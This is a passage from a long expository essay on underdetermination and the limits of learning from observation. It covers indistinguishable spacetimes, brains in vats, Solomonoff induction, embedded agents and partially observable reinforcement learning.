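Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, similarly distinguishes rivals that fit the same data from rivals that share all their observable consequences. One can always construct a rival that fits the data so far, but Worrall sees no reason to think the data support it equally well. Sharing every observable consequence is a much stronger condition. The agent can tell the large ring with one burnt-out lamp from the ring of eight once it reaches that lamp, but no observation will ever distinguish the ring of four from its double.

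Permanent rivals are easy to produce if any rival counts. For any theory, one can propose that the world obeys it only when someone is looking. Kyle Stanford objects that this just repeats Descartes's evil demon argument, which threatens every belief about the world equally. He finds the Newtonian example little more convincing, since a physicist can decline to say how fast the universe as a whole is moving without losing anything worth keeping from the theory.

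### Universes that no observer inside them could tell apart

General relativity is a more serious case, because the theory allows the rivals. No signal travels faster than light, so an observer at a given place and time can have received signals only from a limited region of spacetime, the observer's "observational past". In *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times*, Malament (1977) builds on work by Clark Glymour and asks what observers could conclude if they knew the complete geometry of that region. These observers have perfect instruments and unlimited bandwidth, so no sensor, however wide, could reveal anything they can't learn.

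One of Malament's examples is a universe with a single dimension of space, $x$, which contracts and then expands very fast. Its geometry is

$$ds^2 = dt^2 - \cosh^2(t)\,dx^2 ,$$

and a ray of light moves through it at $dx/dt = \pm 1/\cosh t$. From the infinite past to the infinite future, the ray covers only

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\cosh t} = \pi .$$

Even an observer who lives forever therefore sees at most a strip of width $2\pi$. Suppose we cut out a strip of exactly that width and join its edges, so that space becomes a closed loop. No observer in either universe can tell which of the two they are in. If the contents of the endless universe repeat every $2\pi$, it has infinitely many copies of each galaxy, while the loop has only one, but no observer ever sees two copies.

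Living forever would help in other universes. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, for example, an observer who stayed in one place forever would eventually receive signals from everywhere. But at any moment, everything that observer had seen would also fit a universe that was about to end.

Malament conjectured that nearly every universe has a double of this kind. He calls a spacetime $M$ weakly observationally indistinguishable from $M'$ if the observational past of every event $p$ in $M$ has the same geometry as that of some event $p'$ in $M'$. Observers in $M$ can then never rule out $M'$, even if some observers in $M'$ can rule out $M$. In his sketch of an argument, the "clothesline construction", the observational pasts from $M$ hang side by side in a new universe, and almost anything can fill the gaps between them.

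Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, turned the sketch into a proof. He begins with a list of events $p_1, p_2, \dots$ whose observational pasts together cover all of $M$. For each event he takes a separate copy of $M$ and cuts slits in it outside that event's past. He then adds further copies in between and links them all into an endless chain by gluing the edges of each slit to those of a slit in the next copy. Anything that passes through a slit comes out in the neighbouring copy.

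Every event in $M$ lies in the past of some $p_i$, and the copy made for $p_i$ leaves that past intact. So every observer in $M$ has a counterpart in the chain who sees exactly the same things. Every small patch of the chain matches a small patch of $M$, so any law that constrains spacetime patch by patch, as Einstein's equation does, holds in the chain if it holds in $M$. Cosmologists commonly assume that the laws they find nearby apply everywhere, but Manchak's theorem is compatible with that assumption, so making it doesn't settle the overall shape of the universe.

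The only exception to the theorem is a universe in which a single observer can see all of spacetime. Manchak calls such universes "causally bizarre", and they contain paths that loop back into their own past.

Some facts about the whole universe are easier to establish than their opposites. Malament points out that if a path loops back into its own past anywhere, some observer can see the entire loop and so know it exists. If there is no such path, no observer will ever be sure of that, because there could always be one beyond the region they have seen. The agent in the ring had the same difficulty with burnt-out lamps. A cosmic time function is roughly a single clock that orders events across the whole universe. *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) extends these results to cosmic time by proving that any spacetime is weakly indistinguishable from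 one that has no such function.

There is disagreement about how seriously to take Manchak's chain. The gluing leaves out the edges of the slits, which leaves holes, and *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that the construction needs infinitely many of them. In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, Fano and Cinti (2021) argue that a universe can match ours patch by patch without being physically reasonable, and they propose a further condition that Manchak's universes fail. If they are right, we can conclude less about our own universe from the theorem than it seems. But the objection doesn't apply to Malament's endless line and closed loop, which have no holes.

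The loop alone refutes the strong claim, because even an observer with a perfect sensor and unlimited model capacity and time could not tell whether space goes on forever. The weak claim still holds, since it covers only what affects the sensor, and the regions in question never affect it.

### New instruments and indirect evidence

In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that nobody can be sure two theories will stay equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their argument, scientists keep inventing instruments, which changes what they can observe. They also need background assumptions to derive predictions from a theory, and those assumptions change too. Any judgment that two theories are equivalent therefore depends on the science of the day.

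A question that seems impossible to settle by observation may become answerable with a new instrument. The robot that sees only the colours of playing cards could learn the full order of the deck if someone gave it a camera that could read the faces. But the robot would then have a different sensor, and the strong claim is about what any given sensor can distinguish. If the robot could build the camera itself and have it signal each card's face in flashes of red and black, then the different orders of the deck were never equivalent, because the interface covers every sequence of actions open to the robot, including those that build instruments. Astronomers learned about Jupiter's moons in this way, by looking through a telescope with the eyes they already had.

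Better instruments would not help Malament's observers either, because they already know everything about the region they can see. To see further, they would need signals faster than light, which would require different physics.

Defenders of underdetermination have a more general answer to Laudan and Leplin. They compare complete systems of belief, which include all the background assumptions, so none are left outside to change. They also say that the problem remains if a theory always has some equivalent rival, even if each rival eventually fails.

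Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories with identical consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. One may follow from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere, while the other does not. For instance, an agent might explore a thousand rings and find, from small faults in the lamps, that nearly all of them have eight rooms. It then has good reason to think that the next ring has eight as well, even if that ring's lamps are faultless and a ring of four would look the same.

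This reasoning is sensible, and scientists rely on it constantly. In terms of Bayes's rule, though, it gives the agent better starting odds for the new ring, and the readings from that ring still don't change those odds. An agent in the rare faultless ring of four would reason the same way and be wrong. Malament makes a parallel point about cosmology: an observer's counterpart in the other universe is equally entitled to any theory the observer extrapolates from what is visible. Indirect evidence can make a belief about an unobservable difference reasonable, but it doesn't let the agent find out whether the belief is true, which is what the strong claim requires.

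### Settling for the observable

Van Fraassen proposes a more modest aim for science. In his "constructive empiricism", a good theory has to be right about everything observable, but we can accept it without believing its claims about the unobservable. Two theories that agree on everything observable are then equally good, and nobody needs to choose between them.

Critics reply that van Fraassen's caution, applied consistently, would also rule out believing a theory's claims about tomorrow's observations, since those go beyond today's evidence too. Van Fraassen answers that we have to take some risk to use a theory at all, and that believing only its claims about observations is the smallest risk that will do. In his view, believing the rest adds risk without making the theory more useful, and accepting some risk is no reason to accept more.

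Van Fraassen's position resembles the weak claim but is more demanding, because being right about the observable includes being right about things that nobody happens to observe. The coin under the cup is observable in this sense, because anyone who lifted the cup would see it. An agent whose only sensor is a thermometer in another country can't reach even van Fraassen's modest goal. For that agent, the equivalent of his position would be to believe only in its own future readings, which are all that the epsilon-transducer describes.

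An agent can always limit itself to claims about its observations, but it then gives up the original question of what lies behind them. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, makes this point about attempts to replace a theory with a list of its observable consequences. Such a list is not a rival to the theory, because it gives no account of what lies behind the observations.

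### Settling for structure

Structural realists think that science discovers how the parts of the unobservable world are related, but not what those parts are in themselves. Worrall revived this view in 1989 by arguing that Augustin Fresnel had been right about the structure of light but wrong about its nature. Fresnel derived correct equations for the reflection of light while believing that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. The ether turned out not to exist, but the equations survived intact in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

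Structural realism deals well with some of the ambiguities in earlier sections. A structural realist would say that the undetermined scale of an unseen Lorenz coordinate is only a label. They would also say that if one agent explains its readings by lamps and another explains the same readings by a rotating drum, the two agree on the structure.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for an early version of structural realism. If we know only that *some* relations with a certain structure hold among hidden things, we know almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have that structure. Structural realists therefore have to say which relations they mean, and doing so requires more than a description of structure.

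A simpler problem for the claim about narrow sensors is that many of the differences an agent can't detect are themselves structural. A ring of four rooms and a ring of eight have different numbers of parts, and a closed loop and an endless line have different shapes. Knowing only structure would be a fine result if the agent could know all of it, but it can learn only the part that affects its readings.

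### Brains in vats and simulated worlds

The best-known case of two worlds with the same interface is the brain in a vat, which receives from a computer exactly the signals that a normal brain receives from its body. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that we can rule out one version. In that version, the brain has always been in the vat and the machinery that stimulates it arose by chance, so neither has ever had contact with people who talk about real trees or brains.

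Putnam's premise is that a word refers to something only if its speaker has some causal connection with that thing, or with things one could describe it in terms of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* reconstructs his argument as follows. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains, because I have never had contact with one. At most it refers to some feature of the computer program. But my word "brain" does refer to brains. Therefore I am not a brain in a vat.

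The obvious worry about the second premise is that someone who doesn't know whether they are in a vat may not know whether they are speaking ordinary English or the vat's version of it. Defenders reply that speakers of any language can use their own words to say what those words refer to. Others read the argument as starting from our ordinary scientific beliefs about brains and computers and showing that the vat hypothesis does not fit with them.

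Even if the argument succeeds, it does not apply to a brain moved to a vat last night, because that brain's words would still refer to the things it used to see. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that the argument also does not remove the original fear. If brains in vats can't form the thought that they are in vats, then perhaps we too are in a situation that we lack the concepts to describe.

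A speaker cannot use Putnam's argument to find out whether they are a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat can go through the same steps on the same evidence. Its conclusion, "I am not a brain in a vat", will even be true in its own language, where the words mean something else.

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) accepts that he cannot rule out a lifelong simulation, but denies that it would make most of his beliefs false. He breaks the hypothesis into three parts: computation underlies physics, beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and our minds are also outside that world but interact with it. None of these would mean there are no tables. People didn't conclude that tables were an illusion when they learned that tables consist of atoms, or later that atoms obey quantum mechanics. If computation underlies atoms, that is another surprising fact about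 what tables are made of.

The answer depends on whether a simulated table is a real table. Chalmers argues that it can be, because a simulation detailed enough to track every particle has all the causal structure that physics requires. He says it doesn't matter what carries out the computation or why someone built the simulation, but the simulation has to cause the person's experiences in the right way. Hanley (2016) disagrees because of how words for kinds of things work in natural language, and concludes that Chalmers's view is "not an antidote to skepticism".

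If Chalmers is right, his argument protects many everyday beliefs, but it does so by treating them as weaker claims. "There is a table here" is true in both worlds because it leaves open what tables ultimately consist of. He concedes that "there is much knowledge that we lack" about what they consist of.

His answer also depends on the history of the simulation. Someone who has always lived in one is mostly right about the world. If the person and the simulation both began recently, and the person has false memories of an earlier life, they are right about the present but wrong about the past. Someone who grew up outside and entered a simulation yesterday is right about the past but wrong to think they are in a Las Vegas casino. All three could have the same memories and current experiences, so they can't tell which of their beliefs are false.

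Some questions that no observation can settle would matter a great deal. Chalmers believes that his friends are conscious. In a simulation, some of them might have minds outside it, as he does, while others might be only parts of the program. He stays neutral on whether a program can be conscious. Two such friends could behave identically for a lifetime, though only one might be able to suffer.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

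It is unclear how many theories have permanent rivals. The philosopher John Earman thinks that a few real examples, such as the indistinguishable spacetimes, should make us suspect that we have missed others only because we lack imagination. Most philosophers of science disagree, because the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher asks the sceptic to "give us a rival explanation", so that scientists can judge whether it is serious.

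Kyle Stanford thinks that this debate has concentrated on the wrong rivals. Even when evidence could eventually rule out every false theory, scientists can go wrong because nobody has thought of the true one yet. He argues from the historical record that this is the normal situation. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage, the evidence they already had also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

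When Uranus deviated from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had readings that favoured his theory decades before he proposed it, but more readings of the same kind would only have measured the discrepancy more precisely.

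Stanford grants that history gives only fallible evidence for his conclusion, and the cases he relies on may not be typical of every science. His argument also doesn't show that anything is unknowable. Once someone thinks of the missing theory, ordinary observations may be enough to confirm it, as they were for Mercury.

Of the arguments here, only the one from Mercury's orbit threatens the weak claim. Malament's distant regions and Chalmers's underlying computation lie outside that claim because they make no difference to any reading. Mercury's orbit did make a difference, and astronomers recorded it accurately but explained it wrongly. An agent in their position has enough data and time to observe but lacks the right hypothesis, which a larger model might be able to supply.

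## What an unlimited model adds, and why real models are limited

Nineteenth-century astronomers had accurate readings of Mercury's orbit but lacked the theory that explained them. A learner that started with every possible theory could not have this problem. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how such a learner would make predictions. His method, Solomonoff induction, shows how much an agent could gain from a model of unlimited size and what such a model still could not do.

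### Every program at once

Suppose an agent's record is a string of binary digits, and the agent has to predict the next one. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the programs that a particular computer can run. Each program prints a string of digits, which may go on forever. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 30-bit program about a billionth. This weight is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

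The learner deletes every program whose output contradicts the record. Among the rest, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0. If $M(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$, the probability that the next digit is 1 is

$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)} .$$

In a ring of rooms with a light at every eighth step, a learner records 1 for light and 0 for dark. One short program prints this pattern forever. Another prints the same pattern except for a 0 at step 2,000, as if a lamp had burnt out. Both fit the first 1,999 readings. The second program must also specify where the exception occurs. If that makes it 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight, so the learner expects a light at step 2,000. If the reading is dark, the learner discards the first program, and the second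 becomes a leading candidate.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces Solomonoff's method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. He also applies it to Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured before Einstein proposed general relativity. It is unclear how much initial confidence an ordinary Bayesian should give a theory proposed after the evidence is known. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem because its list includes every theory from the beginning, including general relativity, each with a starting weight that depends only on its length.

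### A limit on the total error

Suppose the digits follow a fixed rule, and the shortest program that prints them is $K$ bits long. This program starts with at least $2^{-K}$ of the total weight, and the learner never deletes it. Whenever the learner gives the digit that comes next a probability of one half or less, at least half of the weight is on programs that do not print that digit. The learner deletes them, so the correct program's share of the weight at least doubles. This can happen at most $K$ times, because the share starts at $2^{-K}$ or more and cannot exceed 1. If $K$ is 1,000, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long the sequence.

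In an environment that involves chance, the programs compute probabilities for the next digit, and Bayes's rule lowers a program's weight gradually instead of deleting it at once. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that digit $t$ is 1, given the record so far, and let $M_t$ be the learner's probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K ,$$

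up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives this from the relative entropy, a measure of how much a predictor loses by using the wrong probabilities. At each step the relative entropy is at least twice the squared error, and over the whole sequence its expected total is at most $K\ln 2$.

If the environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, about the length of 125 characters of text, the bound is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. A probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average the learner's probability can be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps. Because the sum is bounded and the sequence is infinite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

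Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes in a random environment, and Hutter shows that Solomonoff's learner makes few more. If both sample each digit from the probabilities they assign, and the informed predictor makes a million errors, a learner with $K = 1{,}000$ makes at most about 38,000 more on average, again up to a constant.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose every digit so far has been a 1. Hutter calculates that the learner's probability of a 0 at step $n$ is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$. This probability is tiny for most large numbers but higher for those with short descriptions. For example, the learner gives a 0 a higher probability at step 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$, than at a typical step of about that size.

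The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly sees the same complicated picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors would allow hundreds of thousands. But once the picture has appeared, the record contains most of the information needed to predict the rest, and Hutter gives a second bound under which only a few more errors are likely.

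### Good predictions in the wrong world

The bound compares the learner's probabilities with the true ones along the sequence the agent actually observes. It does not guarantee that the learner will recover the hidden state or find the true mechanism. Hutter says explicitly that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the environment.

The ring of eight rooms with two lamps and the equivalent ring of four with one show the difference. No reading changes the odds between them, so the odds depend only on the lengths of their programs. If the ring of four takes five fewer bits to describe, the learner gives it 32 times the weight. An agent in the ring of eight will then always favour the ring of four, even though it predicts every reading correctly.

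The learner may also be unable to find the state even when it has the right law. In the ring with random jumps, a learner in the odd-numbered rooms will soon predict light with a probability close to the correct 25%. Its squared error will then be almost zero, but it still can't tell which dark room it is in.

The bound also does not cover the readings the agent would have had if it had acted differently. A prior that discourages an agent from exploring can leave it ignorant of most of its world, as a later section explains.

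### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, or equivalently on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what comes after a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then print 1 forever". But one could design a language in which the second instruction is a single basic command and the first takes many lines, and a learner that used this language would predict a 1.

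The choice of computer can raise the error bound only by a limited amount. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching computers adds at most the interpreter's length to $K$. With a 500-bit interpreter, $K$ for a 1,000-bit environment rises to at most 1,500 bits, and the bound on the squared error rises from 347 to at most 520. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of computer.

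In the short run, however, the choice can determine every prediction. This is a problem for arguments about very short records, such as the three webcam frames of a falling apple discussed later. Hutter suggests giving the learner all existing scientific knowledge at the start, so that even its first prediction draws on a long record. That would help a human scientist, but it isn't available to an agent that has only ever had one narrow sensor.

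A computer without odd built-in biases would be better. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider calling a computer natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some standard computer that everyone accepts. But the obvious choice of standard computer is the most natural one, which makes the definition circular. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls finding a formal definition of natural computers the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

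### Why no computer can run the method

To add up the weights, the learner has to know which programs will eventually print the record. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no algorithm can always distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. The learner can approach the total from below by running more programs for longer, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that nobody can tell how close the approximation is.

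In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can replace Solomonoff's learner. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can calculate the predictor's forecast at each step and print the other digit. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem only because no program can calculate its forecasts.

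Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction do not always converge, and Neth argues that this undermines the usual defence of the method. Its supporters say that the choice of computer doesn't matter because learners with different computers converge as the data accumulate, and that uncomputability doesn't matter because real agents can use computable approximations. But an agent can have either the guarantee of convergence or a method it can run, not both. Neth concludes that Solomonoff induction can't provide a universal starting point for real learners.

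### Having the truth on the list

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Solomonoff's bound requires this, since $K$ is infinite if no program computes the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the requirement mild, because every physical system we know of is computable.

Most learners have much shorter lists of hypotheses, and they can exclude a hypothesis without meaning to. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who wants to know what fraction of ravens are black and considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing a million ravens, all black, this person gives the next one a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 of being black. But the probability that the fraction is exactly 1 is still zero, because spreading probability evenly over all fractions gives each exact fraction a probability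 of zero, and Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If the person had given "all ravens are black" an initial probability of one half, a hundred black ravens would have raised it to 99%.

The example also shows that a learner can predict very well while giving the truth no weight. More generally, Hutter proves that Solomonoff's learner does almost as well as any predictor that a computer can run, even in an environment that no program describes. Its extra loss, measured by relative entropy, is at most about $K\ln 2$, where $K$ is now the length of the *predictor's* program. Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute. A short program can still estimate the bias from the frequency of heads, so Solomonoff's learner can too. The learner can therefore predict well without the true environment on its list, as long as the list includes a program that predicts that environment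 well.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several "no free lunch" theorems, some with William Macready, which show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The proof is short for binary sequences. If all strings of 100 binary digits are equally likely, then exactly half of the strings that begin with any given 50 digits have a 0 as their 51st digit. Every predictor is therefore right half the time on average, whether it uses a vast model or always guesses 0.

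Solomonoff's learner avoids this result because it does not treat all strings as equally likely. It also starts with coin tosses, but uses them to write programs rather than strings, and the outputs of random programs are far from uniformly distributed. Hutter says this step "defeats these negative implications".

An unlimited model relies on the assumption that the world is likely to have a short description. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs. If a string of 100 digits has no program shorter than 100 bits, the bound allows 100 wrong predictions, so it guarantees no correct predictions. The success of science suggests that our world is much more regular than a typical string, but a larger model could not supply this regularity in a world that lacked it.

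### Converging without knowing it

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold defined a different kind of success, in which the learner has to name the right hypothesis instead of assigning probabilities. The learner receives data one item at a time and makes a guess after each. It "identifies the truth in the limit" if, from some point on, its guesses are correct and never change.

A learner in a ring of rooms can do this by always guessing the smallest ring that fits the record. After seven dark readings, it guesses a ring with one dark room. A light eighth reading rules out every ring with fewer than eight rooms, because in a smaller ring the learner would be back in a room it had already found dark. The learner then guesses a ring of eight rooms with one lamp. If every later reading fits this guess, the learner never changes it.

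But the learner can't know that it has finished. In the ring of 2,000 rooms with one burnt-out lamp, it would make the same guess at the same point and keep it until it reached the faulty lamp. As with Moore's machines, it could be certain only if it already knew a maximum size for the ring.

Some classes of hypotheses can't be learned even this way. Gold considered a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language but is never told that a sentence is wrong. Suppose the language may be any finite set of sentences or one infinite set that contains them all. If the learner ever guesses the infinite language, it has heard only finitely many sentences, and the true language may consist of just those. Nothing it hears later would correct the mistake. If it never guesses the infinite language, it fails when that is the right answer. A learner that is also told which sentences are wrong can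 solve this problem, because if the language is finite, it will eventually learn that some sentence doesn't belong. Similarly, an agent whose sensor reports only what is present may be unable to learn what is absent, however large its model.

### An agent inside its environment

So far, the learner has been outside the world it predicts. A real agent is part of its environment, and philosophers and computer scientists call such an agent "embedded". This causes a problem for Solomonoff's learner. No program can compute its forecasts, so a world whose events depended on those forecasts would generally not be computable either, and so would not be on the learner's list.

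An embedded agent also has limited room for a model of its world. Imagine a world of 100 switches, 40 of which make up the agent. The other 60 switches have $2^{60}$ possible arrangements, but the agent's switches have only $2^{40}$, so each state of the agent has to stand for about a million arrangements of the outside world on average. An agent made of 60 switches could hold a copy of the other 40, but not a separate copy of itself as well. If every part of a world can vary independently, no agent inside it can be large enough to contain a complete copy of that world.

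A regular world is easier to model. If a short rule determines all 100 switches, the agent can store the rule and use it to work out any switch it needs, one at a time. So an embedded agent could have a complete theory of a simple world, even though it can't hold a full copy of an arbitrary one.

### Questions that a device cannot answer

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that embedded agents face a further limit unrelated to memory. He defines an inference device by two functions of the whole history of the universe. The setup function gives the device's configuration, including the question put to it. The conclusion function gives its yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The definition covers instruments that observe the present, computers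 that predict the future, and archives that recall the past.

Every such device has a yes-or-no question that it can't reliably answer. Suppose a computer has to predict at 11 o'clock whether a lamp will be off at noon, and the lamp is wired to be on at noon if the computer answers yes and off if it answers no. Either answer will be wrong. Wolpert's proof doesn't need special wiring, because in a deterministic universe one can always ask about the later states that would follow if the computer said yes.

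More time or computing power would not help, and neither would a program that contained the correct answer. The result does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert concludes that even if the universe is deterministic, Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the future predictable.

In a second theorem, Wolpert proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if someone can choose their setups independently. If device A can infer B, some setup of A guarantees that its answer will match B's. If B can infer A, some setup of B guarantees that its answer will be the opposite of A's. Someone could choose both setups at once, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different. So two rival agents can't both predict each other perfectly, however large their models are.

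Despite these limits, another computer whose answers had no effect on the lamp might predict it perfectly. Wolpert points out that his limits often do not matter in practice, because we usually care about particular questions, and for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. The theorem matters little to an agent watching a distant planet through a telescope, because the agent's conclusions do not affect the planet. It matters more when an agent predicts the behavior of people who will hear the prediction.

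### Worlds bigger than the agent

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. An agent in such a world may not have room for the best fixed solution to its problem. It can do better by what researchers call tracking, which means continually adapting to the part of the world it is currently dealing with.

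Suppose a robot spends a month on each floor of a hundred-floor building. Each floor has its own pattern of lights, and the robot can remember only one pattern. It will predict the lights well for most of each month if it overwrites its memory whenever it moves, but badly on nearly every floor if it learns a single compromise and then stops learning. The building never changes, but to the robot it seems to change every month, because the robot can't store what it learned on earlier floors. For the same reason, spending more time in the building doesn't add to its total knowledge.

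*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea mathematically. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite group of cells can serve as an agent, with some cells for inputs, some for outputs and some for memory.

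They prove that the agent's situation is a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states if the rest of the grid can affect the agent's memory from one of its steps to the next only through the input cells. The grid has infinitely many states because patterns on it can be arbitrarily large. The agent's memory has a fixed number of cells, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

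In the ring of 2,000 rooms with one burnt-out lamp, an agent has to distinguish 2,000 places in the cycle to predict the faulty lamp exactly. Eleven bits of memory can be enough, because they allow 2,048 states. Ten bits allow only 1,024, so an agent with ten bits cannot predict every reading, however long it watches the ring.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for embedded agents called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits how well it can achieve this goal, and that it does worse if it ever stops learning. In an experiment, they trained neural networks to produce actions that a simple predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Networks with only linear layers maintained their scores and generally did better when they were larger, while the scores of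 standard nonlinear networks collapsed. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues note that unstable training may explain part of the difference.

The proof that an agent should never stop learning applies to agents that pursue interactivity, and other goals may be easier. An agent that only has to predict the lights in a ring of eight can stop learning once it has found the pattern. An environment with infinitely many states can also be easy to predict. If only a blinking light reaches the agent's inputs, a two-state model is enough, whatever happens elsewhere on the grid. The big world hypothesis is therefore a claim about the environments and goals of real agents, and it does not follow from embedding alone.

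### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

An agent with limited room will often have to choose among hypotheses that are all false. The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what Bayesian learning does in this case. Under fairly general conditions, the probability ends up concentrated on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of distance is again relative entropy. If the true probabilities are $p_i$ and a hypothesis gives $q_i$, it is

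$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

or the average number of bits of evidence per reading that would count against the hypothesis if the truth were available for comparison.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. These are 0.03 and 0.15 bits per toss from the true distribution, so each toss favours 50% by 0.12 bits on average. After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% will typically be a few thousand to one. With more data, the agent will become practically certain that this biased coin is fair.

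If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on either. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at around $3^{100}$, or roughly $5\times10^{47}$, to one in favour of one hypothesis. The agent will be overwhelmingly confident in that hypothesis, and after enough further tosses it will be just as confident in the other.

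Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, so the agent cannot learn from it that they are all wrong. In the ring of eight rooms with one lamp, an agent that considers only biased coins will settle on a coin that gives light one time in eight. It could find its mistake by checking the record against this hypothesis. The lights are always exactly eight steps apart, and with such a coin the chance of 20 gaps of eight in a row is less than one in $10^{26}$. The agent would learn from this check that it needs a new hypothesis, but not which one.

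### When a coarse model is enough

A false model can still be adequate for some purposes. The agent that mistakes the ring for a biased coin will get the lamp's yearly electricity use exactly right. But the same model is useless if the agent has to press a button, before seeing the reading, every time it is in the lit room and at no other time.

A smaller model sometimes loses nothing the agent needs. For example, bisimulation merges equivalent states, and the details this removes don't matter to an agent that cares only about its readings. An agent whose goal depends on only some of those readings may need even less detail.

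In other cases the loss is small because the missing detail rarely matters. The agent with ten bits of memory can expect a light at every eighth step, ignore the burnt-out lamp, and be wrong only once in every 2,000 steps. Over a journey of 100 steps from a random starting place, its chance of making a mistake is 5%. If that mistake would be fatal, however, 5% may be too much, and the danger would be hard to see in an average over all steps.

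How well a coarse model works also depends on whether its errors grow. The error from a small omission stays small in a stable system, but in a chaotic one it soon ruins a forecast, even if the model is otherwise perfect, unless new readings let the agent correct the error before it grows.

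## When the answer is in the data but out of reach

A feature of the world is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Real agents have limited data and limited time to analyse it, and either limit can leave an identifiable feature unknown.

### A lock that gives no clues

An agent faces a lock with ten buttons that opens only after the right sequence of 12 presses. After the last press, a lamp lights if the whole sequence was right; otherwise it stays dark and the lock resets. Until then, nothing the agent observes depends on whether its presses have been right.

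With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $A^H$ possible sequences, or $10^{12}$ here. Each failure rules out only one, so an agent that never repeats a sequence needs half a trillion attempts on average. At one press per second, trying every sequence would take 380,000 years.

The lock is still identifiable, because any two locks with different codes respond differently to some sequence. It is also very simple, since its hidden state has only two values at each step, "right so far" and "wrong", and its code is only 40 bits long. The lamp can convey at most one bit per attempt, and at that rate 40 attempts would be enough. But the agent is already almost certain that the lamp will stay dark, so its first attempt provides an average of only $4\times10^{-11}$ bits. A model with unlimited capacity would have the same evidence and the same trillion candidate codes.

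Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use a lock of this kind to explain why the number of attempts needed to learn to act in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They then ask which POMDPs avoid the problem.

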